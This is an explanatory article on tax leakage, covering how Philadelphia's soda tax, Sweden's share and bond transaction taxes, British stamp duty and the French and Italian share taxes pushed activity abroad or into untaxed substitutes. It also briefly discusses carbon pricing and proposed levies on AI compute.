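# When a levy in one country drives activity abroad: transaction taxes, carbon prices and AI compute

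## What does it mean for a taxed activity to leave a jurisdiction?

A unilateral levy is a tax or charge that one jurisdiction imposes while others do not. The jurisdiction may be a country, a bloc such as the European Union, or a single city. People who owe such a levy can avoid it by carrying on the same activity somewhere else, which they could not do if the tax were worldwide. How many do so depends largely on what the government taxes and how much it costs to move that thing or replace it with something untaxed.

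A government designing a levy chooses a tax base and a taxable event. The tax base is the quantity it charges the levy on, such as the value of shares traded, tonnes of CO2 or hours of chip use. The taxable event is the act that triggers the charge, such as using a local broker, registering a share or running a data centre. Two levies can take the same percentage of the same share trade and differ only in the taxable event. If using a local broker triggers the levy, an investor can avoid it by using a broker abroad. That does not work if the trigger is the entry of a new owner in the company's register.

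### Four responses to a levy

Someone facing a levy can pay it, do less of the taxed activity, switch to an untaxed substitute, or move the activity somewhere without the levy. Philadelphia's tax on soft drinks shows all four responses. On 1 January 2017 the city began charging distributors 1.5 cents per ounce on sweetened drinks, including diet drinks. *The Impact of Soda Taxes* (Seiler, Tuchman and Yao, 2020) uses checkout records from 357 shops in the city and 870 around it. Shops passed almost all of the tax on to customers, raising the price of taxed drinks by 34%.

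Some shoppers kept buying in the city and paid the tax. Sales of small containers, which people tend to buy cold and drink at once, fell by only 10%. Other shoppers bought fewer drinks, and a modest number switched to untaxed fruit juice, but there was no significant switch to bottled water. Many bought the same drinks just outside the city. For every 100 ounces that city shops sold before the tax, they sold about 54 afterward. Shops within six miles of the city line sold roughly 24 ounces more, so total sales of the drinks covered by the tax fell by about 22 ounces.

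The effort of travelling to shop outside the city explains much of the pattern. City sales of large packs fell by 53%, and sales outside the city made up for much of that fall. There was no cross-border shopping for small packs, because a single bottle of soda isn't worth the drive. Sales also fell less in poorer neighbourhoods, which Seiler and colleagues attribute to poorer households owning fewer cars and having fewer members who commute out of the city. The levy's base was therefore mobile among some customers but nearly fixed among others.

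Estimates of the cross-border effect differ. Roberto and colleagues had earlier found that sales in border shops offset only 24% of Philadelphia's lost sales, but they counted only shops within three miles of the city and excluded New Jersey. *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases*, which pools data on drinks taxes in several American cities, reports no significant change in sales in bordering areas. Its estimate is a 2.4% fall, with a confidence interval from a 12.8% fall to an 8.1% rise. Philadelphia illustrates the mechanism well, but its results are a poor guide to how strong the effect will be elsewhere.

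Substitution and relocation can also happen together. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) describes investors who avoid a tax on share trading by going to a foreign market and buying a different security that tracks the taxed share. The paper adds that alternatives that don't exist yet can matter too. Setting up a new market or financial product has a fixed cost, which a large tax base can make worth bearing. Philadelphia's shoppers changed their habits within about four months because the shops across the city line were already there. Where the alternative has to be built first, early results may make a levy look more successful than it is.

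### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the increase abroad that a levy causes, divided by the reduction it causes at home. The term comes from climate policy. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it this way for CO2 emissions. The same ratio works for share trades or chip-hours.

Suppose a levy cuts an activity in one country by 30 units, from 100 to 70. If activity abroad rises by 24 units as a result, the leakage rate is 24/30, or 80%, and the world total falls by only 6. If activity abroad rises by 3 units instead, the leakage rate is 3/30, or 10%, and the world total falls by 27. The home figures are the same in both cases, so leakage can't be measured from them alone.

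In general the worldwide reduction equals the home reduction multiplied by one minus the leakage rate. A rate of 100% means that the levy has achieved nothing worldwide. Above 100% it has made matters worse, which for carbon can happen if production moves to plants that emit more for each tonne of steel or cement. The rate can also be negative: a carbon price at home may speed up the invention of cleaner methods which foreign firms then adopt. (Observed carbon leakage has mostly been well under half; IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* cites averages of 25% and 13%.)

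It is difficult to show that a levy caused a change in activity abroad, because that activity rises and falls for many reasons. A researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without the levy. Seiler and colleagues used shops more than six miles from Philadelphia for comparison, on the grounds that few city shoppers would go that far, and checked that sales there had not risen. Researchers studying national taxes rarely have such a convenient control group.

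The leakage rate also leaves out substitution within the jurisdiction. If a Philadelphian switches from soda to equally sugary juice from the same shop, leakage is zero, but the tax hasn't improved that person's health. Where untaxed substitutes do the same harm, a low leakage rate is therefore weaker evidence of success than it may seem.

Whether leakage matters depends on what the levy is for. If the aim is to raise revenue, the treasury in the example loses 30 units of tax base in both cases, whether they went abroad or vanished. If the aim is to reduce a worldwide harm, such as climate change, only the units that vanished count as a benefit, so the benefit is 6 units in the first case and 27 in the second. If the harm is purely local, like noise, all 30 units count as a benefit in both cases.

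Governments often give more than one reason for a levy, and the reasons can conflict. Campbell and Froot point this out for taxes on share trading. Curbing excessive trading requires investors to trade less in total, while raising money requires them to keep trading and pay the tax. If the trading moves abroad instead, the tax achieves neither aim.

### Revenue when the base can move

The revenue from a levy is the rate multiplied by the base, and the base itself depends on the rate:

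R = t × B(t)

Revenue R is the tax rate t multiplied by B(t), the amount of taxed activity that remains at that rate. Raising the rate collects more tax on the activity that stays but loses all the tax on the activity that leaves. Revenue therefore grows only if taxed activity shrinks by a smaller proportion than the rate rises.

Suppose the tax base is 100 units without a levy, and each dollar of levy per unit drives out 5 units. A levy of $2 leaves 90 units and raises $180, while a levy of $4 leaves 80 units and raises $320. Now suppose the activity is easier to move, and each dollar drives out 20 units. A levy of $2 leaves 60 units and raises $120. Doubling it to $4 leaves 20 units and raises $80, a third less. Revenue is highest at a levy of $2.50, which raises $125.

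Philadelphia's mayor first proposed a tax of 3 cents per ounce, twice the rate the city adopted. Seiler and colleagues estimate that revenue would peak at 1.63 cents, and that at 3 cents the city would have collected about 30% of that maximum. The 30% is a rough figure, because they assume that shoppers would keep responding to price as they did at 1.5 cents, and they warn that predictions far from the actual rate are less reliable. Still, it is clear enough that the higher rate would have raised less revenue.

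The calculation also gives two elasticities, each the percentage change in purchases for a 1% rise in price. Sales inside the city fell by 1.35%, but total purchases by the same shoppers, inside and outside the city, fell by only 0.65%. The first figure determines revenue and the second determines how much people drink. The difference between them is relocation, meaning purchases that moved outside the city. If the tax had covered an area too wide to drive out of, and every cross-border shopper had gone back to buying at home, the existing rate would have raised 1.45 times as much. The rate that maximises revenue would then have been about 3.5 cents, which would have made the mayor's proposal of 3 cents sensible.

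### Shares, carbon and computing power

A securities transaction tax takes a small percentage of the value of each trade in shares, bonds or related contracts. Rates are usually quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a tax of 50 basis points on a £10,000 purchase comes to £50. *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* (2016) dates the British stamp duty to 1694, and the United States taxed stock trades from 1914 to 1965. Even a low rate can be large compared with the other costs of trading. In the early 1990s, by Campbell and Froot's figures, large American investors paid about 30 basis points for an average trade in American shares, so a 50-point tax would have more than doubled their costs. Countries also tax different events. Britain taxes the registration of a new owner, while Sweden taxed the use of Swedish brokers, and much of the trading moved to London.

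An emissions trading system puts a price on carbon by limiting its quantity. The government caps total emissions from the plants covered by the system and issues allowances up to that cap, typically one per tonne. Each firm must hand in enough allowances to match its emissions, and firms may trade them. A firm that can cut a tonne for less than the price of an allowance will do so, and then sell the allowance or avoid buying one. Firms whose cuts would be more expensive will buy allowances instead. The resulting price works like a levy on each tonne. Under free allocation, governments give firms allowances without charge, mainly to discourage them from moving production. The price still works like a levy in this case, because a firm that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have got by selling it. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*,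 count 38 such systems in operation in 2025, covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

Carbon is also unusual in that emissions can leak without any factory moving. When countries with a carbon price burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. Chen and colleagues call this the energy channel and distinguish it from the competitiveness channel, in which firms with a carbon cost lose sales to places without one or shift investment there.

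Compute, the third case, is the processing that computer chips do to train or run AI models. Engineers measure it in operations, chip-hours or money. Most of it happens on AI chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. Companies install these by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that supply the chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, separates two uses of the chips. In training, a model learns to recognise patterns from very large collections of text, images or other data. In inference, the finished model answers questions and performs tasks.

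Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Frontier training, which makes the most capable models, can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The weights are a computer file, so a company can copy them to a data centre in another country and run the model there. A charge on training and a charge on use therefore apply to different events, which may take place in different jurisdictions.

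A compute levy is a charge on compute, or on the chips and data centres that supply it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many possible taxes, including ones on data centres' electricity, computer equipment, chip imports and the tokens (fragments of text) that models process.

Some supporters of a compute levy want to raise revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about three quarters of US federal tax revenue to labour, a base that AI may erode, though they advise against taxing compute for now. Other supporters want to slow AI down. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, note that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI.

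## Why did Sweden's transaction tax drive share trading to London?

Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 to 1991, and in those years a large part of the trading in its biggest companies moved to London. Parliament approved the tax over the objections of the Finance Ministry and business. According to Campbell and Froot, the tax's supporters in the governing party disliked seeing bright young people earn so much for work that seemed to produce nothing, but did not think trading itself was harmful. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, put more weight on the government's need for money, though they too mention resentment of high pay in finance.

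At first the buyer and the seller each paid 0.5% of the value of a trade. An investor who bought shares and later sold them therefore paid 1% over the round trip. The rate and the scope changed several times:

| In force from | Change | Tax on a round trip in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1984 | The tax begins | 1% |
| 1 July 1986 | The rate doubles | 2% |
| Early 1987 | Dealers start paying half the normal rate on trades with one another | 2% |
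| 1 January 1989 | The tax extends to bonds, bills and contracts based on them | 2% |
| 15 April 1990 | The tax on bonds, bills and related contracts ends | 2% |
| 1 January 1991 | The rate halves | 1% |
| 1 December 1991 | The tax ends | None |

Campbell and Froot date the tax on dealers to early 1987, but Barr and Sellin, who both worked at Sweden's central bank, date it to January 1989.

### A tax on Swedish brokers

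The complaint was about brokers, so the government taxed their services. The tax applied to trades made through a registered Swedish broker, which Swedish residents had to use for any share deal of meaningful size. Gifts, inheritances and small private sales of shares were not subject to the tax because they involved no broker.

Suppose that in 1987 an American pension fund sold SEK 1 million of Ericsson shares to a British one. If they used a broker in Stockholm, each fund owed 1%, for a total of SEK 20,000. They could avoid the tax by using a broker in London, and the buyer would get the same shares. Campbell and Froot observe that a share in Volvo has no perfect substitute, but that a foreign broker is an almost perfect substitute for a Swedish one.

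Swedish investors found it harder to avoid the tax. To trade without a Swedish broker, they had to set up a company or establish legal residence abroad, and the state charged three times the round-trip tax on any money they moved out, or 6% when the tax was 2%. They would have had to buy and sell the whole sum more than three times to save anything, even before counting the cost of the foreign company. For someone who traded only occasionally, it was cheaper to pay the tax or trade less.

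The government does not seem to have examined any of this closely beforehand. In *Motion till riksdagen 1989/90:Sk41*, a proposal from the conservative opposition to abolish the tax, Lundgren complains that ministers had introduced and doubled it without an inquiry or the usual consultation. His party had proposed a narrower change in January 1989, according to Wachtmeister and Lundgren (1989) in *Motion till riksdagen 1988/89:Fi85*. It wanted to halve the tax on shares and exempt foreigners altogether. The exemption would have removed foreigners' reason to avoid Stockholm's brokers, but the government would have lost the revenue from those who still used them.

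### How much trading left Stockholm

Campbell and Froot obtained central bank figures on where investors traded the shares of up to 19 large Swedish companies. The figures show Stockholm's portion of the combined turnover in Stockholm, London and New York, though little of the trading took place in New York. Many Swedish companies issued both restricted shares, which only Swedes could own, and unrestricted shares, which foreigners held in disproportionate numbers. The figures also show trading in unrestricted shares separately.

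| Stockholm's share of trading | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, company average | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Unrestricted shares, company average | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, was an extreme case. Only 27% of the trading in its shares took place in Stockholm in 1988, and 23% in 1989.

Campbell and Froot conclude that foreigners mostly responded by trading abroad and Swedes mostly by trading less. This fits Barr and Sellin's report that trading on the Stockholm exchange became thinnest in the shares of small and medium-sized companies, which foreign dealers presumably had less reason to handle. The tax would have prevented more trades in those shares than it moved abroad.

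Better evidence on foreigners comes from Frank Russell Securities, a firm that tracked what a group of large American institutions paid to trade. In 1987 these investors paid an average of 136 basis points in tax on a round trip in Swedish shares. In 1990 they paid 26, although the full rate was 200 in both years. Their commissions had stayed about the same, and there is little sign that they were trading Swedish shares less. They had found ways around the tax. Some involved trading in London or New York, but others involved trading in Sweden without a Swedish broker, so the fall in tax paid overstates how much of their business went abroad.

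Moving their trading abroad also took these institutions years. In 1987, after three years of the tax, they were still paying two thirds of it, even though they were highly professional investors. Campbell and Froot suggest that brokers elsewhere needed time to build up the staff and expertise to handle Swedish shares.

Umlauf's *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market* (1993), which covers 1980 to 1987, finds that a large proportion of trading moved to London when the tax rate rose to 2%. It also finds that the tax lowered share prices and turnover but did not reduce volatility, as some people hope such taxes will. The Government of Canada's *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a background paper that draws on Umlauf, reports that 60% of trading in the 11 most active share classes moved to London. Those classes made up half of all Swedish share trading, so 30% of the total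 left. By 1990, more than half of the total had left.

People often repeat that last figure as the result of the whole episode, and critics of the tax sometimes went further. In autumn 1989 the board of the Stockholm exchange, including its trade-union member, called unanimously for repeal on the grounds that 80% of Swedish share trading took place abroad. Lundgren quotes this approvingly, but he also prints turnover figures from Aktiefrämjandet, an association that promoted share ownership, and these imply about half as much. The estimates for 1989 compare as follows:

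| Trading covered | Share outside Stockholm, 1989 |
|---|---|
| Swedish shares by value, from Aktiefrämjandet (Lundgren) | 41% |
| Average large company (Campbell and Froot) | 43% |
| Average large company, unrestricted shares only (Campbell and Froot) | 58% |
| Ericsson (Campbell and Froot) | 77% |
| Swedish share trading, according to the exchange's board (Lundgren) | 80% |

Much of the disagreement is about which shares to count and how to average them. Campbell and Froot's average gives every company equal weight, so Gambro, a smaller firm with 92% of its trading still in Stockholm, counts as much as Ericsson. An average weighted by the value of trading would probably show a larger loss. So "more than half" fairly describes the loss of trading in shares that foreigners could buy, but exaggerates it for Swedish shares as a whole. The board's 80% looks like a figure for Ericsson and perhaps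 a few similar companies.

Sources disagree about how quickly trading moved abroad. According to Aktiefrämjandet, turnover in 1987 was SEK 125 billion in Stockholm and about SEK 30 billion abroad. By those figures, only 19% of trading was abroad a year after the rate doubled, compared with the 30% derived from Umlauf. The slower move fits better with what the American institutions were paying.

None of these percentages is a leakage rate, because they include changes in trading that the tax didn't cause. Between 1987 and 1989, turnover fell by SEK 17 billion in Stockholm and rose by SEK 45 billion abroad. The second figure is 265% of the first, but share prices were climbing and foreigners were taking more interest in Swedish companies, so trading would have grown anyway. Without the tax, turnover would presumably have risen in Stockholm too, so the tax reduced trading at home by more than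 17 billion and increased it abroad by less than 45 billion.

### What the share tax raised

The share tax raised about SEK 2.2 billion in gross revenue in 1989, according to Lundgren, which matches a 2% charge on Stockholm's turnover that year. The Government of Canada paper puts revenue at SEK 4 billion in 1988, but adds that falling receipts from the capital gains tax cancelled out almost all of it. Gains are taxed only when investors sell, so receipts fall when they sell less. Barr and Sellin mention that investors could also deduct the transaction tax they had paid from their capital gains tax, which offset the revenue more directly.

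Lundgren claims that the tax lost the treasury about 800 million kronor, because the 2.2 billion it raised was less than the roughly 3 billion lost in taxes on capital gains and brokers' profits. He compares 1989 with the first half of 1986, when the market was rising strongly, and attributes the whole decline to the tax. The net revenue was probably much smaller than the gross, but Lundgren's figures don't establish that it was negative.

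### Why bond trading stayed in Sweden

The tax on bonds arose separately, after the city of Stockholm lost SEK 450 million on interest-rate futures and options in early 1987 and the insurance company Folksam lost 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the Swedish Trade Union Council, blamed the money markets and called for a tax on them. The government agreed, officially because it wanted to treat these markets like the stock market.

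Sweden taxed bonds and other debt securities at far lower rates than shares. The tax on a round trip was 3 basis points for a bond with more than five years to run and 0.2 basis points for a security with less than 90 days to run. On SEK 1 million, that came to 300 kronor and 20 kronor respectively, compared with 20,000 kronor for shares.

Even so, bond trading in the tax's first week was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was down about 98%. Options trading practically disappeared. Trading in bills, which are short-term government debt and were taxed at the lowest rates, fell only about 20%. In 1989, by Barr and Sellin's figures, money market turnover fell to SEK 532 billion from about 1,750 billion the year before, and one of Sweden's two options exchanges had to close.

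Most of this business stayed in Sweden, where traders replaced the taxed instruments with untaxed ones that did much the same job. One taxed instrument was the bond future, an exchange-traded contract that fixes the price of a bond to be delivered later. Two banks could get nearly the same protection against interest rate changes by signing an untaxed forward rate agreement with each other. By mid-1989 the market had standardised these agreements to expire on the same dates as the futures they replaced. Investors also turned to debentures, which the tax didn't cover, and to variable-rate notes, which they could trade without a broker.

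This explains how a tax of 3 basis points could shrink its own base more than one of 200. A trader who wanted to own part of Ericsson had to buy Ericsson shares somewhere, but one who wanted exposure to Swedish interest rates could choose among several contracts and switch between them at very little cost. Campbell and Froot think bond trading stayed in Sweden only because the local alternatives were cheaper than going abroad and few foreigners traded in this market. They think some of it might have left eventually if the tax had lasted.

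The Finance Ministry had expected the tax to raise SEK 1,500 million a year. Campbell and Froot report that it raised about 50 million a year on average, and 80 million in its best year. According to Bäckström, in *Motion till riksdagen 1989/90:Sk42*, the government's repeal bill put the cost of abolition at about 400 million, which implies higher revenue but is still little more than a quarter of the forecast. Hardly any trading went abroad, so the leakage rate would have been close to zero even though the tax had lost most of its base.

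Opposition members of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, complained that much of the bond trading had moved to Copenhagen. The government denied that the decline in the money market followed directly from the tax. Bäckström, a Left Party member who wanted to keep the tax, repeated the government's reasons, which were that activity was also falling in other countries and that the Swedish state was borrowing less because its finances had improved.

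The government's point has some merit, because the 85% fall is measured from a baseline a year and a half earlier, and futures trading had been shrinking since the proposal became public. But futures trading dropped sharply again in the month the tax began, and trading in both bonds and futures recovered after the tax's repeal in April 1990. A gradual improvement in the state's finances can hardly explain both the drop and the recovery.

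### Would the shares have gone to London anyway?

The case against the share tax is less clear-cut. Campbell and Froot's location figures begin in 1988, when the tax was already four years old, so they don't cover how much Swedish trading took place in London before it. Trading patterns were also not yet settled, because Sweden had opened its stock exchange to foreign investors only in 1980. According to a motion put to the Riksdag in the 1986/87 session, foreigners then accounted for 10–15% of ownership and trading. Some of London's later business in Swedish shares must have come from foreigners who had never dealt in Stockholm, so that part was new trading rather than trading that had moved.

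London was also becoming a better place to trade. In 1986 the "Big Bang" reforms ended fixed commissions there and opened the exchange to outside firms. By early 1990, Lundgren says, trading in Sweden cost three times as much as in London or New York. London attracted trading in shares from all over Europe. According to the Government of Canada paper, London handled about a third of the trading in French and German companies, and its share of trading in Swiss companies rose from 16% to 22% in the two years to 1993. Those countries also taxed transactions for some or all of this period, but mostly at 15 to 30 basis points, when Sweden was charging 100 on every purchase and another 100 on every sale.

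London attracted a third of French and German trading despite those countries' small taxes, so it would probably have attracted a good part of Sweden's even without a Swedish tax. In 1989 the average large Swedish company had 43% of its share trading abroad, only about ten percentage points more than the French and German figure. The comparison is crude, because the dates and the mix of companies differ, and the gap is far larger for Ericsson. But it is a reason not to attribute the whole 43% to the tax.

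The gap between restricted and unrestricted shares is weaker evidence of the tax's effect than it appears. Foreigners couldn't own restricted shares, so London dealers would have concentrated on unrestricted ones even without the tax.

In 1989 Sweden abolished most of its exchange controls, which had limited how Swedes could move money out of the country. Barr and Sellin say that the loss of share trading became especially evident afterwards, and the government noted a marked rise in cross-border dealing. The end of the controls complements the tax as an explanation. The controls had kept Swedish investors' money at home, which protected a tax that depended on their using Swedish brokers. Once the controls were gone, more people could act on the incentive the tax had created years before. Bäckström makes the same complaint from the left, arguing that the government deregulated so quickly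 that it undermined its own tax.

Lundgren, who wanted the tax abolished, calls it the dominant cause but concedes that it was not the only one and that foreign brokers had become more skilful competitors. The American institutions' records support his view on foreign investors, since those who went to London only for its lower commissions would have had no reason to stop using Swedish brokers for trades in Sweden.

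### What came back after repeal

By 1991 the government had its own reasons to drop the tax. It pointed to the harm thin trading did to small investors and smaller companies, and it was preparing for closer ties with the European Community. The budget was also in balance, as Barr and Sellin note, so the government could afford to lose the revenue.

Stockholm recovered part of its trade. Between 1991 and 1992, its share rose from 52% to 56% for the average company and from 40% to 50% for unrestricted shares. For Ericsson, it rose from 23% in 1989 to 41% in 1992. The gap between the two averages, 14 percentage points in 1988 and 12 in 1991, narrowed to 6. One would expect this narrowing if the tax had been pushing foreigners away. London's general attractions can't explain it, because they did not disappear in December 1991.

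Trading in Stockholm also increased. In *The Impact of Transaction Costs on Turnover and Asset Prices*, Swan and Westerholm's model used only information from before each change to predict turnover as a percentage of the total value of Swedish shares. It predicted a rise from 18% to 22% after the tax rate was halved, and then to 30% after the tax was abolished. Turnover did rise by about that much, but it took 14.5 months to do so. Some of the increase would have been trade returning from London, and some would have been Swedes resuming trades they had given up, but the Stockholm turnover figures don't distinguish between the two.

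Stockholm's share of trading recovered only partly, however. It was 56% in 1992, with no tax, compared with 61% in 1988, when the tax was at its highest. The share had kept falling in 1991, even after the rate had halved. London might have kept gaining regardless of the tax. Or trading that has moved may tend to stay, even after the original reason for moving has gone, because buyers and sellers both prefer a market where many others already trade. One year of figures after repeal, with a currency crisis in its last months, is too little to tell which explanation is right. If the second is, the ten points that Stockholm regained in unrestricted shares understate how much trading the tax had driven out.

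## Which transaction taxes have been harder to escape, and why?

While Sweden was losing share trading to London, Britain charged 0.5% on purchases of British companies' shares and collected most of it. Campbell and Froot report that the large American institutions that learned to avoid most of Sweden's tax still paid close to the full 0.5% on British shares. They could avoid the Swedish tax by using a broker outside Sweden, but Britain taxed the change of ownership, and they could not acquire a share without one.

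### British stamp duty

Stamp duty began as a charge on the paper document that transferred ownership of a share. The transfer had no legal force without an official stamp, so buyers had a strong reason to pay. Since 1986, stamp duty reserve tax has covered paperless trades at the same rate, and people usually call both taxes stamp duty.

Suppose a fund agrees to buy £1 million of shares in a British company. The agreement triggers stamp duty of 0.5%, or £5,000. The trade will normally settle through CREST, the electronic system that records the change of owner. If the fund placed the order with a broker in New York, it would still owe the tax, because it would still need the transfer of ownership. London brokers could deal in Volvo or Ericsson shares without stamp duty, so the tax gave nobody a reason to move trading in foreign shares elsewhere.

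The tax covered more trades in law than in practice. Campbell and Froot note that in the early 1990s the authorities did not try to collect the reserve tax on trades between two foreign investors.

Investors can also trade a British share without changing its registered owner. A bank becomes the registered owner of a block of shares and issues certificates against them, called depositary receipts, which investors then trade among themselves. To limit this way of avoiding the tax, Britain charges 1.5%, three times the normal rate, when shares go into a depositary receipt scheme or a clearance service, which also holds shares in its own name while investors trade them. This charge is often called a "season ticket", according to the British tax authority's consultation *Modernisation of the Stamp Taxes on Shares Framework* (HMRC, 2025). Paying it saves money only if the shares then change hands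 more than three times.

Since January 2024 the 1.5% charge has not applied to newly issued shares. A British company can therefore issue shares directly into an American clearance service, where investors can generally trade them without paying stamp duty. The charge still deters investors from moving existing shares out of the taxed system.

In the second half of 1992, trading in American depositary receipts (ADRs) for British shares came to £24.3 billion, or 16% of all trading in British shares and their ADRs. Of this, £10.5 billion took place in London, so ADR trading in American markets made up only about 9% of all trading in British shares and their ADRs. Some of the ADR trading would have happened without the tax, because ADRs also spare American investors the trouble of dealing in a foreign currency.

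### Derivatives and lost turnover

Derivatives are a bigger loophole. A future on the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, pays according to the level of the index, and no shares get a new registered owner. Britain does not tax futures, and it taxes options on shares only when the holder exercises them. A dealer who sells an option often buys some of the shares as protection, but members of London's futures and options exchange could do that without paying duty. Trading in FTSE 100 futures rose by 52% in 1992, to 2.6 million contracts, though trading in options on individual British shares fell slightly.

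Governments could tax derivatives too, but it is hard to find a rate that treats them like shares. Campbell and Froot point out that an investor can reproduce the return on a share by repeatedly trading options, and the return on an option by repeatedly trading the share. Any single rate on options will therefore be too high for some investors and too low for others. Charging a percentage of the price doesn't work for futures, because a new futures contract has a price of zero.

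Other investors traded less. Campbell and Froot offer two rough estimates of how much less. The first comes from statistical studies in which a 10% rise in the cost of trading reduces turnover by 10 to 17% in the long run. Stamp duty was about half the cost of trading British shares, so these studies imply that turnover was less than half what it would have been without the tax. The second estimate compares trading relative to the value of listed companies, which in London in 1992 was 62% of the level on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq combined.

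Neither figure is very reliable. The original British study, by Jackson and O'Donnell, began by estimating 37 coefficients from 83 observations, which makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. London and New York also differ in many ways besides stamp duty. These methods count an investor who switches to futures as one who has stopped trading, so part of the "lost" turnover had moved to futures.

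Stamp duty nevertheless raised £830 million in 1992–93, about three quarters of what a 0.5% tax on all London trading in British shares would have produced. Most of the gap comes from exemptions, chiefly for market makers, the dealers who quote prices at which they will buy and sell a share. In 2024–25, stamp taxes on shares and similar securities raised about £4.3 billion, by subtraction. The Intermediary's *Stamp Duty receipts rose by 20% in 2024-25* reports £18.2 billion from all British stamp taxes, including £13.9 billion from land and buildings, and HMRC's *UK stamp tax statistics* has shares and similar securities as its only other main category.

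The British government plans to replace both stamp taxes on shares with a single securities transfer tax by late 2027 (Investment Week, *Stamp Duty on shares to be replaced by Securities Transfer Tax*, 2026). The draft law keeps the rates of 0.5% and 1.5%. The new tax will apply to securities of companies incorporated in Britain, wherever the trade happens and wherever the buyer and seller are (A&O Shearman, *Tax odyssey II*, 2026). Unlike the current taxes, it will not cover foreign companies that merely keep a share register in Britain.

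### The issuance principle in France and Italy

That change brings Britain closer to what France and Italy already do. Under the issuance principle, a country taxes trades in shares issued by its own companies, wherever the trades take place. Escaping such a tax by relocation would mean moving the company, which costs far more than changing brokers. By contrast, investors could avoid France's older share-trading tax, still in force in 1991, by trading abroad.

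France's current tax on share purchases began on 1 August 2012. It covers shares in companies based in France and worth more than €1 billion, of which there were 109 that year. Euroclear France, the country's central securities depository, collects it. The tax applies to the net amount an investor has bought by the end of the day, so someone who buys and sells the same shares on the same day owes nothing. Market makers and nearly all derivatives are exempt, and American depositary receipts (ADRs) were exempt for the first four months.

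Italy followed on 1 March 2013 with a tax on shares in Italian companies worth €500 million or more. It charged twice as much for over-the-counter trades, which dealers arrange privately, as for trades on an exchange. The tax covered ADRs from the start and derivatives on shares from September 2013. Italy charges a fixed fee on derivatives, which avoids the problem of setting a percentage. The fee originally ranged from €0.025 to €200, depending on the type and size of the contract.

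Both countries have since raised their rates:

| | At the start | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.2% | 0.3% from January 2017, 0.4% from April 2025 |
| Italy, on an exchange | 0.12% in 2013, then 0.1% | 0.2% from January 2026 |
| Italy, over the counter | 0.22% in 2013, then 0.2% | 0.4% from January 2026 |

The French dates come from AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025), a study by a trade body for French financial firms, and the Italian increase comes from LuxCSD's *Amendments to the 2026 Italian Budget Law officially approved* (2026). In October 2025 a French deputy proposed raising the French tax to 0.6% but withdrew the amendment before the debate (Mendes, *Amendement N°I-1487*, 2025).

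### Less trading, or trading elsewhere?

France taxed only some shares, so researchers could compare them with untaxed ones, which nobody could do properly for Sweden. *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) compared taxed French shares with similar Dutch shares that trade on the same exchange, Euronext. *Dodging Robin Hood* (Coelho, 2014) compared French shares with Dutch and Belgian ones, and Italian shares with Spanish ones.

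These comparisons can overstate the fall in French trading, because investors who respond to the tax by buying Dutch shares instead raise trading in the Netherlands. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) therefore compares French shares with those of large companies in London and Frankfurt. It also allows for investors who bought early to avoid the tax, which made August 2012 look worse than the months that followed. Markets Media reports a simpler calculation by the bank Credit Suisse, which compared French shares with other European ones over 20 months.

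| Estimate | Fall in trading in taxed French shares |
|---|---|
| Coelho, first weeks | 24% |
| Coelho, lasting part | 18% |
| Colliard and Hoffmann, September and October 2012, on Euronext | About 10% |
| Credit Suisse, 20 months | 6.4% |
| Eichfelder and colleagues, long run | 2.7–3.6% |

The estimates shrink as the period lengthens, so much of the early fall in trading was probably a matter of timing. Eichfelder and colleagues find a lasting reduction only in the less heavily traded shares, and it is not statistically significant in their main calculation. Trading off the exchange fell more steeply, by around 40% according to the ECB's *Recent evidence on taxing financial transactions* (2013), which presents Colliard and Hoffmann's early results. Coelho found a similar fall that had disappeared by September.

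There is little sign that the missing trades went abroad. Coelho's best test uses the four months in which French ADRs were still exempt. If investors had been moving their trades to America, trading in the French shares should have dropped sharply compared with trading in the ADRs, but it did not. The test is indirect and covers only about 40 companies, but the result is what one would expect, because a French share carries the same tax whether it is bought in London or Paris.

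Some of the trading moved to other securities instead. Eichfelder and colleagues found that trading increased in untaxed shares that were cheap to trade. The most obvious way to escape the French tax was to use contracts for differences, private agreements in which one side pays the other the change in a share's price without either needing to own the share. Nobody had to report these contracts at the time, so Coelho could not measure how many investors switched to them, and there is less evidence about the size of this shift than about any other.

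In Italy, over-the-counter trading fell by 85% relative to Spain, while trading on the exchange showed no fall. Coelho argues that much of the over-the-counter trading moved onto exchanges to get the lower tax rate, and that this hid a decline in the trading already there. Credit Suisse was more sceptical, finding that monthly turnover after the tax rose by 4.9% on the Italian exchange and 24.4% on rival platforms, which was not enough to make up for the fall in over-the-counter trading. Any trades that did switch were still subject to the Italian tax, but were taxed at half the over-the-counter rate.

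The French law also includes a charge of 0.01% on high-frequency traders, firms whose computers place and cancel orders at great speed. Unlike the main tax, it applies only to firms operating from France, and only if they cancel or change most of their orders. Eichfelder and colleagues report that it raised nothing. Firms could escape it by trading from elsewhere or by cancelling fewer orders, so the lack of revenue doesn't show how many moved.

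The main French tax is hard to escape by going abroad, but from 2013 to 2017 it raised between €697 million and €964 million a year, less than the €1.5 billion the government had expected.

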